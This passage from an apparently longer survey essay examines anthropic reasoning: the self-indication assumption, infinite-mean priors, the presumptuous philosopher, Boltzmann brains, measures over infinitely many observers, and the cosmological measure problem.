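Birth rank helps only because no history contains two people with the same rank. More generally, if your evidence fits at most B observers in any world, then E is at most B, and SIA gives a proper posterior for every proper prior. Birth rank doesn't guarantee this limit in a large universe, where many planets could each have a 60-billionth human with exactly your memories.

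### Allowing only priors with a finite mean

The simplest reply is to ban priors with an infinite expected number of observers. *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* proposes such a rule for Beauty's credences, and argues that halfers need it too. Its example is a prison sentence made up of dull awakenings:

1. Two groups of scientists, A and B, have each drawn a number of awakenings from a distribution with an infinite mean. Beauty doesn't know either number, and picks A.
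2. The judge offers to halve her sentence if she switches to B. She has no reason to prefer A's number, so she accepts.
3. Group A reveals its number. The judge offers to let her switch back if she serves four times the halved sentence, which is twice A's number.
4. Half of B's unknown number still has an infinite expectation, so she accepts and ends up with double the sentence she started with.

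This difficulty is real and doesn't depend on SIA, but it assumes that every extra awakening is equally bad, however many there are. If there is a limit to how bad a sentence can be, the trick can fail, so the example may be a reason to bound utility rather than change credences.

The ban would also remove the Shooting Room puzzle. Groups of 1, 9, 90, 900 and so on take turns to bet that a pair of dice won't land double six, and the game ends when a group loses. Each player has a 1 in 36 chance of losing on the dice, yet at least 90 per cent of all players lose. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* traces the conflict to the infinite expected number of players. With these group sizes, the paradox disappears whenever the chance of another round is below one in ten. For example, if each group instead has a 1 in 36 chance of winning, the expected number of players is 35/26 and a player's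 credence in being in the first round is 26/35.

A ban would be convenient, but that doesn't show that the banned priors are unreasonable. If Beauty knows that the researchers are using a fair coin, she knows the chance of each number of awakenings, and she can't change those chances just because the mean is infinite. *To sleep, perchance* argues that nobody could faithfully run such an experiment in a world like ours, where something would eventually stop it. That is plausible for experiments, but cosmologists don't choose how many observers the universe has. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a heavy tail makes the mean infinite, so the ban also requires people to give any such hypothesis a credence of exactly zero.

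Olum's suggestion has more independent support. You would refuse to give a stranger one dollar today in return for a promise to pay you ten dollars tomorrow. You would also refuse if the stranger promised ten million dollars, so your credence in the promise must shrink at least as fast as the promised sum grows. Perhaps a theory should likewise lose probability in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. If the original probabilities sum to one, dividing each by n gives a prior with a finite mean, and multiplying by n, as SIA requires, then restores them.

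But if the penalty also covers the number of humans in a history, it produces exactly the doomsday shift that Olum adopted SIA to avoid, because learning your birth rank cancels SIA's factor of n and leaves the penalty of 1/n. Someone could apply the penalty only to universes, but would then need a reason to exempt human histories. A penalty for complexity, which another commenter on the exponential puzzle favours, doesn't guarantee a finite mean either, because a very short description can specify an enormous number.

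### Working with an improper posterior

Another reply is to accept that the weights have no finite total and use them anyway. Rényi's theory of probability allows this. Dennis Lindley based a 1965 textbook on the theory, but withdrew his support in 1973 after other statisticians derived paradoxes from improper priors. In *Improper posteriors are not improper*, Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2017) apply the theory to improper posteriors, explain the conflicting results in those paradoxes, and conclude that the theory can serve as a foundation for statistics.

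With the 1/n² prior, one can still compare two worlds. The prior odds of 10 observers against 1,000 are 10,000 to 1, and SIA reduces them to 100 to 1. The percentages in the cutoff table are also still valid, but only as probabilities conditional on an upper limit, like those of the traveller who had seen one tramcar.

*On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) explains that conditioning gives an ordinary distribution only if the observed quantity divides the infinite total into pieces of finite weight. Birth rank meets this condition, since the weights of all the people with rank r add up to at most one. Learning only that you exist as an observer leaves the whole infinite total undivided. This approach therefore makes it legitimate to apply SIA first and learn your birth rank afterwards, even though there is no probability distribution between the two steps. It doesn't help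 someone whose evidence fits unlimited numbers of observers.

### Changing the counting rule

SSA multiplies each world's prior by a fraction no greater than one, so a proper prior can't produce an infinite total as long as every world is finite. But SSA has drawbacks, including the doomsday argument, the reference-class problem and several others that Olum lists. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten billion people on tails and N people on heads. Before you learn anything else, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 if N is at least one, but zero if N is zero. Under SIA, the probability falls smoothly towards zero as N does. Under SSA, the strength of the doomsday argument also depends on whether there are long-lived alien civilizations, even ones too far away to ever affect us.

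Barlow points out that if Beauty learns that it is Monday, the standard halfer calculation raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until Monday night to toss it. She would then assign a probability of 2/3 to heads on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, whereas SIA gives 1/2. This is the most serious of these problems because it involves an ordinary coin rather than an exotic population.

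Weatherson (2013), in *Ross on Sleeping Beauty*, tries to keep the answer of 1/3 without the general rule. Weatherson argues that Beauty's credences should match the chances if she supposes that this is her first awakening, and also if she supposes that it is her last. These two principles give 1/3 in the original problem. If tails leads to three awakenings, the general rule gives heads 1/4, but Weatherson's principles also allow 1/5, with 2/5 on the middle tails awakening and 1/5 on each of the other two.

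In the exponential version, credences can satisfy the principles and still sum to one, because the principles don't constrain the awakenings between the first and the last. Beauty then has to treat some awakenings as likelier than others, although she can't tell them apart. Ross (2012), in *All roads lead to violations of countable additivity*, rejects an earlier argument of Weatherson's and traces the tension to the principle of indifference, which forbids such unequal credences. Weatherson concedes that the earlier argument failed and offers new ones. The new arguments show that the original answer doesn't commit anyone to the diverging rule, but they don't provide another rule in its place.

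Radford Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* proposes updating on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists. If each observer has a tiny chance ε of having those memories, the probability that at least one does in a world of n observers is about nε, as long as nε is small, so the result matches SIA. Neal sets aside universes so large that exact duplicates are likely, but the rule is useful there because a probability can't exceed one, so the weights always have a finite total. In effect, 1/ε acts as a cutoff. With the 1/n² prior and ε = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance of at most 1,000 observers is again about 3 per cent. The problem is that ε shrinks as you gather memories, so even an uneventful afternoon would make large populations more probable.

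### Deciding without self-locating credences

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) stops looking for the right self-locating probabilities and asks which decision is correct. Agents in the same position with the same information will decide alike, so each can treat its decision as a choice for all of them. They use the ordinary prior over worlds and never ask which observer they are. Armstrong takes this approach partly because someone who uses SIA and someone who uses SSA can calculate different probabilities and still make all the same decisions.

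Suppose every observer in the 1/n² example can buy a ticket for x dollars that pays one dollar if there are at most 1,000 observers. They all buy or all refuse. If they care about their combined winnings, the expected gain from buying is

Σ P(n) × n × (payout − x).

The factor of n appears again, this time because n people hold tickets. They should each pay up to 52 cents with a cutoff at a million observers, up to 27 cents with a cutoff at 10¹², and up to 3 cents with a cutoff at 10¹⁰⁰, exactly as if they were betting on SIA's probabilities. Without a cutoff, they should refuse to buy at any positive price, because their expected gains are less than five dollars and their expected losses in larger worlds are infinite. They should refuse even at one cent, although they are 99.9 per cent sure of winning.

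This is still an improvement on SIA, which gives no probability to bet on. But in the version with 3ⁿ awakenings, a 50-cent ticket on an even number of flips has no expected value, finite or infinite, because the sum swings between ever larger gains and losses as more terms are added.

If the observers instead care about their average winnings, the factor of n cancels, and they should pay up to about 99.9 cents for the first ticket. Anthropic decision theory therefore separates what to believe from how much the number of winners matters. It avoids the divergence in belief, and the divergence in choice returns only for people whose stakes grow without limit as the population grows.

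Many altruists have stakes like that. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, recommends thinking of yourself as the collection of all your copies and using non-anthropic priors, much as Armstrong does. Tomasik also argues that an altruist should act as if the world is very large, because there is more good to do if it is. This moves the weight that SIA gives to large populations from the probabilities to the utilities.

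Knowing one's birth rank limits the problem for bets, since only one person in each world has a given rank and buys a ticket, but not for acts that affect everyone. With the 1/n² prior and a known rank, the probabilities are well defined, but a policy that gives every person who ever lives the same small benefit has an infinite expected total benefit because the expected population is infinite.

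## What evidence can show in a world with infinitely many observers

In the 1/n² example, every possible world was finite, and SIA failed because the expected population was infinite. If a hypothesis implies an infinite population, SIA makes that hypothesis certain, however improbable it was to begin with. Counting observers then can't help anyone decide which infinite world they live in.

### Why SIA makes an infinite population certain

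Suppose you are almost sure that the universe is finite and contains a billion observers who share your evidence. You give a prior probability of one in a trillion to an infinite universe full of such observers. SIA can't multiply a probability by infinity and then rescale it, but you can put a large number N in place of infinity and let it grow. The odds for the larger universe are then about

(10⁻¹² × N) / 10⁹ = N/10²¹.

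If N is 10²⁴, the larger universe is a thousand times more likely than the smaller one, and its probability approaches one as N grows. If we gave the infinite universe a probability below one, we would be treating it as less likely than a sufficiently large finite universe with the same prior.

Bostrom wrote in *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?* (1998) that if infinite universes are possible, SIA makes it certain in advance that the universe is infinite. Robin Hanson pointed out that the argument needs a non-zero prior for infinite universes, and that a probability of one isn't quite certainty. Bostrom answered that the conclusion is still a heavy one. A prior of exactly zero would block this conclusion, but then no observation could persuade you that the universe is infinite.

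Barlow (2025) shows in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* that one can reach SIA by assuming very little. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether observers occupy cells 1 to N or cells 1 to M, where M is much larger than N, and nobody can see their own cell number.

1. An outside experimenter phones cell 1. Somebody answers in either case, so the experimenter still gives each world a probability of 1/2. The person who answers now knows their cell number and has the same information, so they should agree.
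2. Before the call, that person should have thought all the occupied cells equally likely. The probability of being in cell 1 was therefore 1/N in the small world and 1/M in the large one.
3. For steps 1 and 2 to fit together, P(small) × 1/N must equal P(large) × 1/M. The large world was therefore M/N times as likely as the small one before the call.

The proof doesn't cover an infinite population, because step 2 would require a fair lottery over infinitely many occupied cells. Barlow nevertheless accepts that plausible extensions of this reasoning lead to a credence of one that the universe is infinite, without any observations. This certainty depends on taking a limit, but the assumptions behind the finite rule are hard to reject.

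### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA uses only finite worlds. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, physicists in the year 2100 have two remaining candidates for a final theory. The first implies a trillion trillion observers and the second a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists plan a simple experiment to refute one of them, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Suppose they run it anyway and the result favours the first theory, with only a one-in-a-billion chance that such a result is wrong. The philosopher would still give odds of a thousand to one in favour of the second theory.

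Olum, who sides with the philosopher, defends this kind of reasoning with an analogy. Experimenters flip a coin and need ten subjects if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. If they draw the subjects at random from a large pool, being chosen is evidence for tails at odds of 100 to 1. If they had guaranteed you a place either way, being chosen wouldn't be evidence for either result. Olum argues that existing is like being drawn from the pool, because nothing guaranteed that you in particular would exist. The analogy is weak because it relies on a pool of people who exist whether or not they are chosen, and people who were never born don't exist.

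Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, objects that the finite thought experiment obscures SIA's worst consequence, which is that any viable theory with infinitely many observers is already decisively favoured over both of the physicists' candidates. Ćirković also criticizes Olum's treatment of a theory on which planets form only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy. The Sun is at about that distance, which seems to support the theory strongly. But a rival theory with planets everywhere implies more observers, so SIA makes it much more probable at the start, and the successful prediction only makes the two theories about equally probable. Olum finds this counterintuitive but correct. Ćirković replies that calling a theory improbable because it implies few observers merely restates SIA.

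The same bias affects ordinary science. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that if the universe is finite but very large, SIA would make us confident that the average galaxy contains many inhabited solar systems, even after we account for having seen no aliens. They call this absurd. It is a more damaging example than the philosopher because biologists and astronomers are trying to find out how easily intelligent life evolves.

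Olum's possible remedy, a prior inversely proportional to the size of the universe, would remove the bias between finite theories. An infinite universe would then have a prior of zero, and zero times infinity has no definite value. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* extends the remedy with surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal quantities and allow division by them. An infinite universe with α observers gets an infinitesimal prior proportional to 1/α, and SIA multiplies it by α, so finite universes can be given any desired share of the posterior.

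The construction shows that SIA doesn't strictly force anyone to be certain of an infinite universe. But it works backwards from the desired posterior, and it needs arbitrary upper and lower limits on how large an infinite population can be. The paper's other defence is that current cosmology suggests an infinite universe anyway, so being certain of one doesn't conflict with observation. But that doesn't answer the complaint that SIA makes the observations unnecessary.

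### Why every observation occurs somewhere

Catching a large fish is evidence that a lake contains mostly large fish. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* points out that this inference fails if every possible lake contains infinitely many large fish and infinitely many small ones. SIA has the same problem comparing any two hypotheses that both imply infinitely many observers with your evidence, as in the earlier comparison of planet-dwellers and Boltzmann brains. Treating all infinities as equal leaves the prior odds unchanged whatever you observe.

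This would matter less if it affected only a few odd pairs of hypotheses. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, argues that it affects nearly all of them. Black holes slowly evaporate by giving off random radiation, and there is a minute chance that the radiation will include any given object, such as a boot, a computer or a human brain in a particular state. If the chance is p for each black hole, the chance that at least one of n independent black holes produces the object is

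1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which approaches one as n grows, however small p is. Random collisions in a gas cloud could have the same result. So if the universe is infinite and random enough, someone somewhere makes every observation that a human could make.

Bostrom compares two theories on which the universe has infinitely many observers. On one, the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, the value that astronomers measure. On the other, it is 3.1 kelvin. Both theories give a probability of one to the statement "someone measures 2.7 kelvin", so by Bayes's theorem that statement favors neither theory over the other. Astronomers could learn that the universe is infinite, but after that their observations would not help them choose between infinite theories. The same argument applies to any other scientific question.

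Counting only accurate perceptions as observations doesn't help much, because if a fluctuation can produce a brain that seems to see a blue table, another can produce the brain together with the table. Bostrom allows that galactic superclusters may be too large to arise this way, but that would solve the problem for only a small part of science.

Bostrom's own solution is to update on "we measure 2.7 kelvin" and treat ourselves as a random sample of observers, as SSA recommends. On the 3.1-kelvin theory, only a tiny fraction of observers would get our result, so the measurement strongly favours the 2.7-kelvin theory. But Bostrom assumes a finite number of observers for this calculation. In an infinite world, the calculation needs a way to assign proportions without counting observers.

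SIA does even worse if the universe is infinite under only one of the theories. Suppose the 2.7-kelvin universe is finite and the 3.1-kelvin universe is infinite. A few observers in every region of the infinite universe have faulty instruments and measure 2.7, so infinitely many observers there make that measurement. Someone who follows SIA and measures 2.7 kelvin should therefore become certain that the temperature is 3.1.

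### What Boltzmann brains add

Bostrom's solution assumes that observers who evolved on planets vastly outnumber those who arise by chance. Boltzmann brains, which arise by chance, are a problem because some theories reverse this ratio. In Ludwig Boltzmann's theory, a fixed stock of particles interacts forever, and every arrangement with the right total energy eventually comes arbitrarily close to occurring. Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so isolated brains form far more often than planets with life. Dorr and Arntzenius note that nothing we have observed contradicts this theory. It implies that the observations like ours and the observations unlike ours are both countably infinite, so it isn't clear what "most" means in the objection that most observations would be nothing like ours.

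They first consider a finite version, in which one theory implies that an enormous number of Boltzmann brains will form after the stars have died, and the other includes a mechanism that prevents this. For illustration, suppose both theories imply 10¹² ordinary observers, and the first adds 10²⁴ brains, of which 10⁹ happen to have ordinary-seeming experiences.

| | With brains | Without brains | Odds against brains |
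|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction with ordinary-seeming experiences (SSA) | about 10⁻¹² | 1 | about a trillion to one |
| Number with ordinary-seeming experiences (SIA) | 1.001 × 10¹² | 10¹² | about even |

So under SSA, someone drinking tea at a desk has overwhelming evidence about the far future of the universe. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* uses a similar case to argue that SSA has its own presumptuous philosopher problem. Dorr and Arntzenius accept that the tea is strong evidence, but add that a theory with an ad hoc mechanism for preventing Boltzmann brains might deserve a much lower prior.

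The physicist Sean Carroll objected to this style of reasoning with a theory on which ten trillion intelligent lizards live near the star Tau Ceti. If the only other observers are on Earth, then under SSA our being human is evidence against this theory. Dorr and Arntzenius reply with a theory on which human-like creatures usually have three or more DNA base pairs and only rarely two. Discovering that we have two would surely be evidence against that theory. They see no important difference between the cases, since it shouldn't matter that we learned we were human long before we learned about our DNA. This is a good reply if the lizards are similar enough to us to count as observers, but SSA doesn't specify whether they are.

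If the era of Boltzmann brains never ends, infinitely many of them will share your exact evidence. SIA then makes the theory that predicts them certain. If that theory also implies only finitely many ordinary observers, SIA makes it certain that you are a Boltzmann brain. But then your memories of learning physics are accidents, and you lose your reason for believing the theory.

### Updating on the fact that someone has your evidence

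Full non-indexical conditioning, Radford Neal's rule of updating on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists, tries to avoid self-locating evidence. Its results depend heavily on details that seem irrelevant. In an example from *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, you are in an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely beforehand. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. Updating only on "someone got heads, tails, tails" makes 20 subjects about 7 times as likely as one, when it should be 20 times. Updating on your full set of memories gives a factor of almost exactly 20, because another subject is so unlikely to share them all.

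In small enough universes, the rule agrees with SIA, including in some versions of the presumptuous philosopher problem. Neal accepts the philosopher's conclusion when the theories differ in how densely observers occur, but thinks nothing clear follows when they differ in the size of the universe. Brewer and colleagues consider the rule's conclusions about extraterrestrial life inappropriate for the same reason that people object to the philosopher's conclusion.

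Very large universes cause a different problem, which Dorr and Arntzenius illustrate with a case they call Measuring a Parameter. Two theories imply a vast but finite population. A physical constant is 34.31 according to T1 and 34.59 according to T2. Many observers run the same fairly reliable experiment to measure it. About 1/20 of them get 34.31 if T1 is true, and about 1/1000 if T2 is true. You run the experiment and get 34.31.

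This should favour T1 by a factor of (1/20)/(1/1000) = 50. (Dorr and Arntzenius write "twenty", which appears to be a slip.) SSA gives this factor, and so does SIA if the theories imply equal numbers of experimenters. Neal's rule gives it only while exact duplicates are rare. If the expected number of observers with your exact evidence is λ, and they arise independently, the chance that there is at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). With equal priors, the results are:

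| Expected number with your evidence if T1 is true | Expected number if T2 is true | Odds for T1 under Neal's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | about 50 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | about 32 to 1 |
| 50 | 1 | about 1.6 to 1 |
| 500 | 10 | about 1.00005 to 1 |

As the universe grows, the experiment loses its value as evidence, even though each experimenter is still 50 times as likely to get 34.31 if T1 is true. In an infinite random universe, the odds are exactly even.

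Neal defends setting aside universes large enough to make duplicates likely, and warns that extreme thought experiments have produced spurious paradoxes in other fields. Dorr and Arntzenius call it patently unreasonable to ignore the larger universes. Their objection seems right, because the limits of a method aren't evidence about how large the universe is. It is still reasonable to say that a method works only for universes below a certain size.

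Dorr and Arntzenius object to another way of saving the rule, which supposes that your evidence includes the exact value of some continuous quantity, such as a feature of your mental state. No two observers would ever share that value, so even an infinite universe would be unlikely to contain another observer with the same evidence. Updating on the value would require a more elaborate theory of conditional probability, because its probability is zero. Their objection is simpler: human beliefs can't track a quantity to infinitely many decimal places, so nobody has evidence that precise.

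### How everyday experience supports vast worlds

Isaacs and colleagues show that updating on "someone has this evidence" also makes ordinary experiences count heavily in favour of a vast universe. Suppose there is either one universe or a multiverse of 10¹⁰⁰ universes, each finite and independent of the others, and the prior probability of the multiverse is one in a million. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library of every possible 410-page book in a certain format, which would contain well over 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ books. A universe of the size Isaacs and colleagues assume has room for fewer than 10¹⁵⁰. If you open one of these books and find 410 pages of gibberish, updating in this way makes that exact text strong evidence for the multiverse.

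The chance that anyone ever reads that exact text is tiny under either hypothesis, but it is almost 10¹⁰⁰ times greater if there are 10¹⁰⁰ universes. The odds for the multiverse therefore rise from about 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁹⁴. Reading a history of the Napoleonic wars, or eating a sandwich and noticing enough detail, would have a similar effect.

If evidence consists only of facts about what exists somewhere, it can support a multiverse but never count against one. You can learn that brown horses exist by seeing one, but no ordinary experience could establish that there are no blue horses anywhere.

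Isaacs and colleagues find the same effect under SIA, because a larger multiverse has proportionally more observers with any given evidence. They dislike this result but don't consider it decisive against SIA. SSA avoids the effect because the number of observers with different evidence grows in the same proportion. The consequences are worse for Neal's rule than for SIA applied to finite worlds. Under Neal's rule, everyday experience raises the probability of vast universes, and experiments can't distinguish between theories of a universe that is vast enough. Dorr and Arntzenius warn that this combination could lead to a "truly paralysing sceptical collapse".

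### Doubts about self-locating probability as such

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) questions whether there are any correct self-locating probabilities. If you wake without an alarm, you may be unsure what time it is, but a biological process determined when you woke, and you can base your credences on what you know about it. Adlam calls this superficially self-locating uncertainty. If you know that you have an exact duplicate and wonder which of the two you are, Adlam calls your uncertainty pure self-locating uncertainty. No physical process put you in one body rather than the other, and Adlam argues that no way of dividing your credence between the two is more rational than any other.

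If so, the presumptuous philosopher is wrong to settle a question of physics with such credences, whichever rule they come from. Someone who believes that Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary people may reasonably have a high or a low credence in being a Boltzmann brain. Writers on the multiverse often treat infinite populations as a special difficulty, because no way of assigning probabilities within them is compelling. Adlam thinks no way is compelling for finite populations either, although equal probabilities feel more natural there.

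Adlam concludes that pure self-locating information shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about what the world is like, and suggests rules that keep self-locating credences separate from credences about the world. One of these rules, which Isaacs and colleagues call compartmentalized conditionalization, updates on "someone has this evidence." It therefore fails in Measuring a Parameter, as Neal's rule does. One could reply that a physical process produces each reading, so the uncertainty in that case is only superficially self-locating. Adlam leaves open whether scientists can recast their arguments this way.

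The recasting looks difficult in an infinite world. A physical chance applies to a particular laboratory. If T1 is true, for example, this laboratory had a 1/20 chance of reading 34.31. To use that chance, the experimenter has to pick out the laboratory as "mine", because any other description they could give would fit infinitely many laboratories, which between them show every possible reading.

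## Ways of assigning probability among infinitely many observers

If infinitely many observers get a particular reading, an experimenter can't work out how typical it is by dividing their number by the total, which is also infinite. But observers also have positions, and their arrangement sometimes suggests what proportion of them get that reading.

### Proportions in growing regions

Dorr and Arntzenius begin with a case they call Chessboard. Black and white houses cover an infinite plain in a chessboard pattern. One person is born in each house and spends twenty years locked inside, unable to see the house's colour. If you are still locked in, how confident should you be that your house is black? The natural answer is 1/2, even though infinitely many people live in houses of each colour.

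They call the rule behind this answer limiting proportion:

1. Draw a sphere around any point (on a plain, a circle). Take the observers who spend their whole lives inside it, and find the share of their total lifetime during which they have the feature in question.
2. Let the sphere grow until it has taken in the whole of space.
3. If the share approaches the same number wherever the sphere is centred, use that number as your prior credence that you have the feature.

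The rule applies only if every finite region contains finitely many observers with finite lives and there is a limit to how far anyone travels. In Chessboard, a large circle contains almost equal numbers of black and white houses, so the share of each color approaches 1/2 as the circle grows.

One could object that the circles are an arbitrary choice. If you instead list two residents of white houses for each resident of a black house, the share from black houses approaches 1/3, and nobody is left out. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that such a list has to make ever larger leaps across the plain, for no reason except to produce the chosen number. They think that reasonable priors favour simplicity and that growing circles are much simpler. A critic could redefine distance so that the list follows growing circles too, but physics uses the ordinary definition, and they see nothing wrong with preferring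 quantities that matter in physics.

A more ambitious objection is that credences shouldn't depend on arrangement at all. Suppose some relation pairs each observer with exactly one other, so that everyone is somebody's partner exactly once. Permutation invariance says that your credence that you have a feature should equal your credence that your partner has it. Dorr and Arntzenius show that this rules out any answer in Chessboard:

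1. Arrange all the residents in an endless line, with no first or last member, so that every third person lives in a black house. Let your partner be the next person in the line.
2. By permutation invariance, the credence that you live in a black house equals the credence that your partner does, and also the credence that your partner's partner does.
3. Exactly one of the three of you lives in a black house, so each credence must be 1/3.
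4. Now arrange the same residents so that every fourth person lives in a black house. The same reasoning gives 1/4.

Since the credence can't be both 1/3 and 1/4, anyone who insists on permutation invariance has to be certain that Chessboard is false. The same goes for other infinite worlds, so anyone who insists on it would also have to be certain that the number of observers is finite. Dorr and Arntzenius take this as a decisive reason to reject permutation invariance. The proof resembles Pruss's argument about relabelling lottery tickets, but house residents, unlike lottery tickets, have a physical arrangement that doesn't depend on their labels.

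A drawback of limiting proportion is that it gives up countable additivity. Suppose one house in Chessboard has a flagpole. As the circle grows, the share of people who live exactly ten houses from the flagpole approaches zero, and so does the share at any other distance. Every distance therefore has a probability of zero, like every ticket in de Finetti's lottery. Dorr and Arntzenius don't require countable additivity, so their position is consistent. But if every house displayed its distance from the flagpole, any number you read would refute Chessboard in favour of a rival with a proper distribution, as in Dubins's example. This problem doesn't arise while you know only the colour of your house.

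### When two simple rules disagree

Chessboard has only one obvious simple rule for assigning probability, but Uneven Road has two. Houses stand along an infinite road that runs east and west, with a wall across it at one point. West of the wall the houses are 100 metres apart, and east of it they are 10 kilometres apart. How confident should you be that you live west of the wall?

A large sphere contains about 100 western houses for every eastern one, so limiting proportion gives western houses a probability of 100/101. One could instead start at the wall and add one house on each side at every step. This method ignores the spacing of the houses and gives 1/2.

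The choice affects how strongly your address bears on the theory. Suppose that under a rival theory everyone lives in a sparsely settled area, and you find that you do. The table shows the resulting odds against Uneven Road if the two theories started out equally likely.

| Rule | Credence in living in the west | Odds against Uneven Road if you live in the east |
|---|---|---|
| Growing spheres | 100/101 | 101 to 1 |
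| Equal numbers of houses | 1/2 | 2 to 1 |
| Average of the two, weighted equally | about 0.745 | about 3.9 to 1 |

Dorr and Arntzenius find the first answer somewhat dogmatic, because living in a sparse area doesn't seem like very strong evidence against Uneven Road. They don't see what general principle could support the second. They suggest a compromise, which is to average the answers of all the simple rules and give simpler rules more weight. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the rules, and w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that sum to one, then

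credence that you have feature F = w₁μ₁(F) + w₂μ₂(F) + …

Each μ is a measure over observers, a rule that assigns a share to each kind of observer. If the hypothesis leaves some shares uncertain, the formula uses their expected values.

The Cliff is harder, because both rules look natural and neither seems mistaken. An infinite plain ends at a straight cliff, and the houses get smaller and closer together towards the edge. They stand on lines parallel to the cliff, at distances of ..., 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4, ... metres from it. Black houses are scattered along every line, and they are twice as common on each line as on the next one out. A grey house stands halfway between each black house and the cliff, and a white house stands halfway between each grey house and the cliff.

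If you walk straight towards the cliff from a black house, you pass one house of each colour, which suggests a credence of 1/3 that your house is black. If you walk along a line parallel to the cliff, you pass black, grey and white houses in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, which suggests a credence of 4/7. The grey houses on this line belong to black houses on the next line out, where black houses are half as common, and the white houses belong to black houses two lines out, where black houses are a quarter as common. The equally weighted average of the two credences is 19/42, or about 0.45.

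Dorr and Arntzenius think it is too permissive to count either credence as reasonable, because small changes to the example push the two answers to opposite extremes. Suppose each black house has 999 houses of other colours between it and the cliff, and black houses become 1,000 times as common with each line. The first rule then gives 0.001 and the second about 0.999. Someone who followed only one of the rules would treat the colour of their own house as overwhelming evidence against the theory if that colour was improbable under the rule. The average of the two answers is close to 1/2, so neither colour would be strong evidence against the theory.

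This seems the right attitude when nothing favours one rule over the other, but the proposal is vague because nobody has said how to measure simplicity or turn it into weights. Simplicity is also not enough on its own. "Count rocks as observers" is a simple instruction, and Dorr and Arntzenius admit that the theory needs some further way to exclude it.

### The measure problem in cosmology

Relativity makes disagreements of this kind hard to avoid. In ordinary space, the points within a fixed distance of a centre form a sphere. In relativity, the separation between events combines distance with time, so the closest equivalent of a sphere is a region bounded by hyperboloids, which stretch out to infinity. Such a region will usually contain infinitely many observers, so limiting proportion can't be applied. There are other ways to choose finite regions, but none is overwhelmingly simpler than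 the rest.

Cosmologists face this problem because of inflation, a period of extremely fast expansion in the early universe. In many models, inflation stops in some places, often called pocket or bubble universes, while the space between them keeps expanding and producing new ones. This process never ends and is called eternal inflation. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, explains why physicists find this strange idea attractive. The cosmological constant, which describes the tendency of empty space to expand, is about 120 orders of magnitude smaller than known physics would suggest. In 1987 Steven Weinberg calculated that galaxies could not form if the constant were much larger than a tiny value. If the constant varies between bubbles, and ours is typical of those with galaxies, it should be close to that limit, which is where astronomers later found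 it.

Defining a "typical" observer requires a measure. Freivogel (2011) explains in *Making predictions in the multiverse* that the relative probability of two observations should be the ratio of the number of times each occurs, N_A/N_B, but eternal inflation makes both numbers infinite. The usual remedy is a cutoff, which counts only the events inside a finite region, computes the ratio, and then lets the region grow. The result depends heavily on the region's shape.

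A simplified model shows why. Suppose the number of pockets doubles every minute, and each pocket produces one observer when it is 10 minutes old and another when it is 20 minutes old. Within each pocket, the two kinds of observer are equally common. But among all observers produced before some time T, the younger kind is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common, because it comes from pockets that formed before T − 10, while the older kind comes only from pockets that formed before T − 20. Choosing a later T doesn't change this ratio, because the number of pockets keeps doubling at the same rate. As in The Cliff, every pocket has one observer of each kind, but one way of counting across pockets gives far more of one kind than the other.

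The proper-time cutoff counts in this second way, using the time a clock would show if it had travelled from an initial surface to the event. It fails badly because inflating space grows far faster than the pockets in the model. According to Freivogel, the cutoff makes us e^(10⁶⁰) times more likely to live 13 billion years after our local Big Bang than at our actual time, about 13.7 billion years after it. Cosmologists call this the youngness problem. Dorr and Arntzenius add that, under this cutoff, almost all observers would be freaks who form by chance while their pocket is still lethally hot.

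The scale-factor cutoff measures time by how much space has expanded. The clock advances one unit each time nearby paths through space move apart by a fixed factor, so fast-expanding regions no longer gain an enormous advantage. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) shows that this cutoff gives a finite ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers, which can be small under certain assumptions about which kinds of pocket exist. The cutoff's main technical fault is that paths cross in some places, such as inside galaxies, and an event there can have more than one time. Freivogel objects that predictions about the multiverse shouldn't depend on the details of how matter moves in our galaxy.

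The causal-diamond measure follows a single path through spacetime and counts only the events that can both receive signals from that path and send signals to it, so it doesn't use a global clock. The idea comes from work on black holes, where physicists got misleading results by describing regions that can't communicate as parts of a single picture. The measure depends on where the path begins, so it needs a separate theory of initial conditions. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) reports that one well-known theory of this kind, the Hartle–Hawking wave function, gives the measure a severe Boltzmann brain problem. The measure must also exclude paths that last forever, because their diamonds can contain infinitely many observers.

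These two measures are closely related. *Properties of the scale factor measure* (2008) shows that in expanding regions the scale-factor cutoff is equivalent to weighting observations by their density along a single path, provided the path starts in the longest-lived kind of unstable vacuum. It also found that the scale-factor cutoff gives the observed cosmological constant a much lower probability than the causal diamond does. By 2011 Freivogel thought both measures successfully predicted a positive constant of about the observed size, but warned that both might make a negative one far more likely. Both measures also require every kind of vacuum to decay before it fills with Boltzmann brains, which nobody has been able to show.

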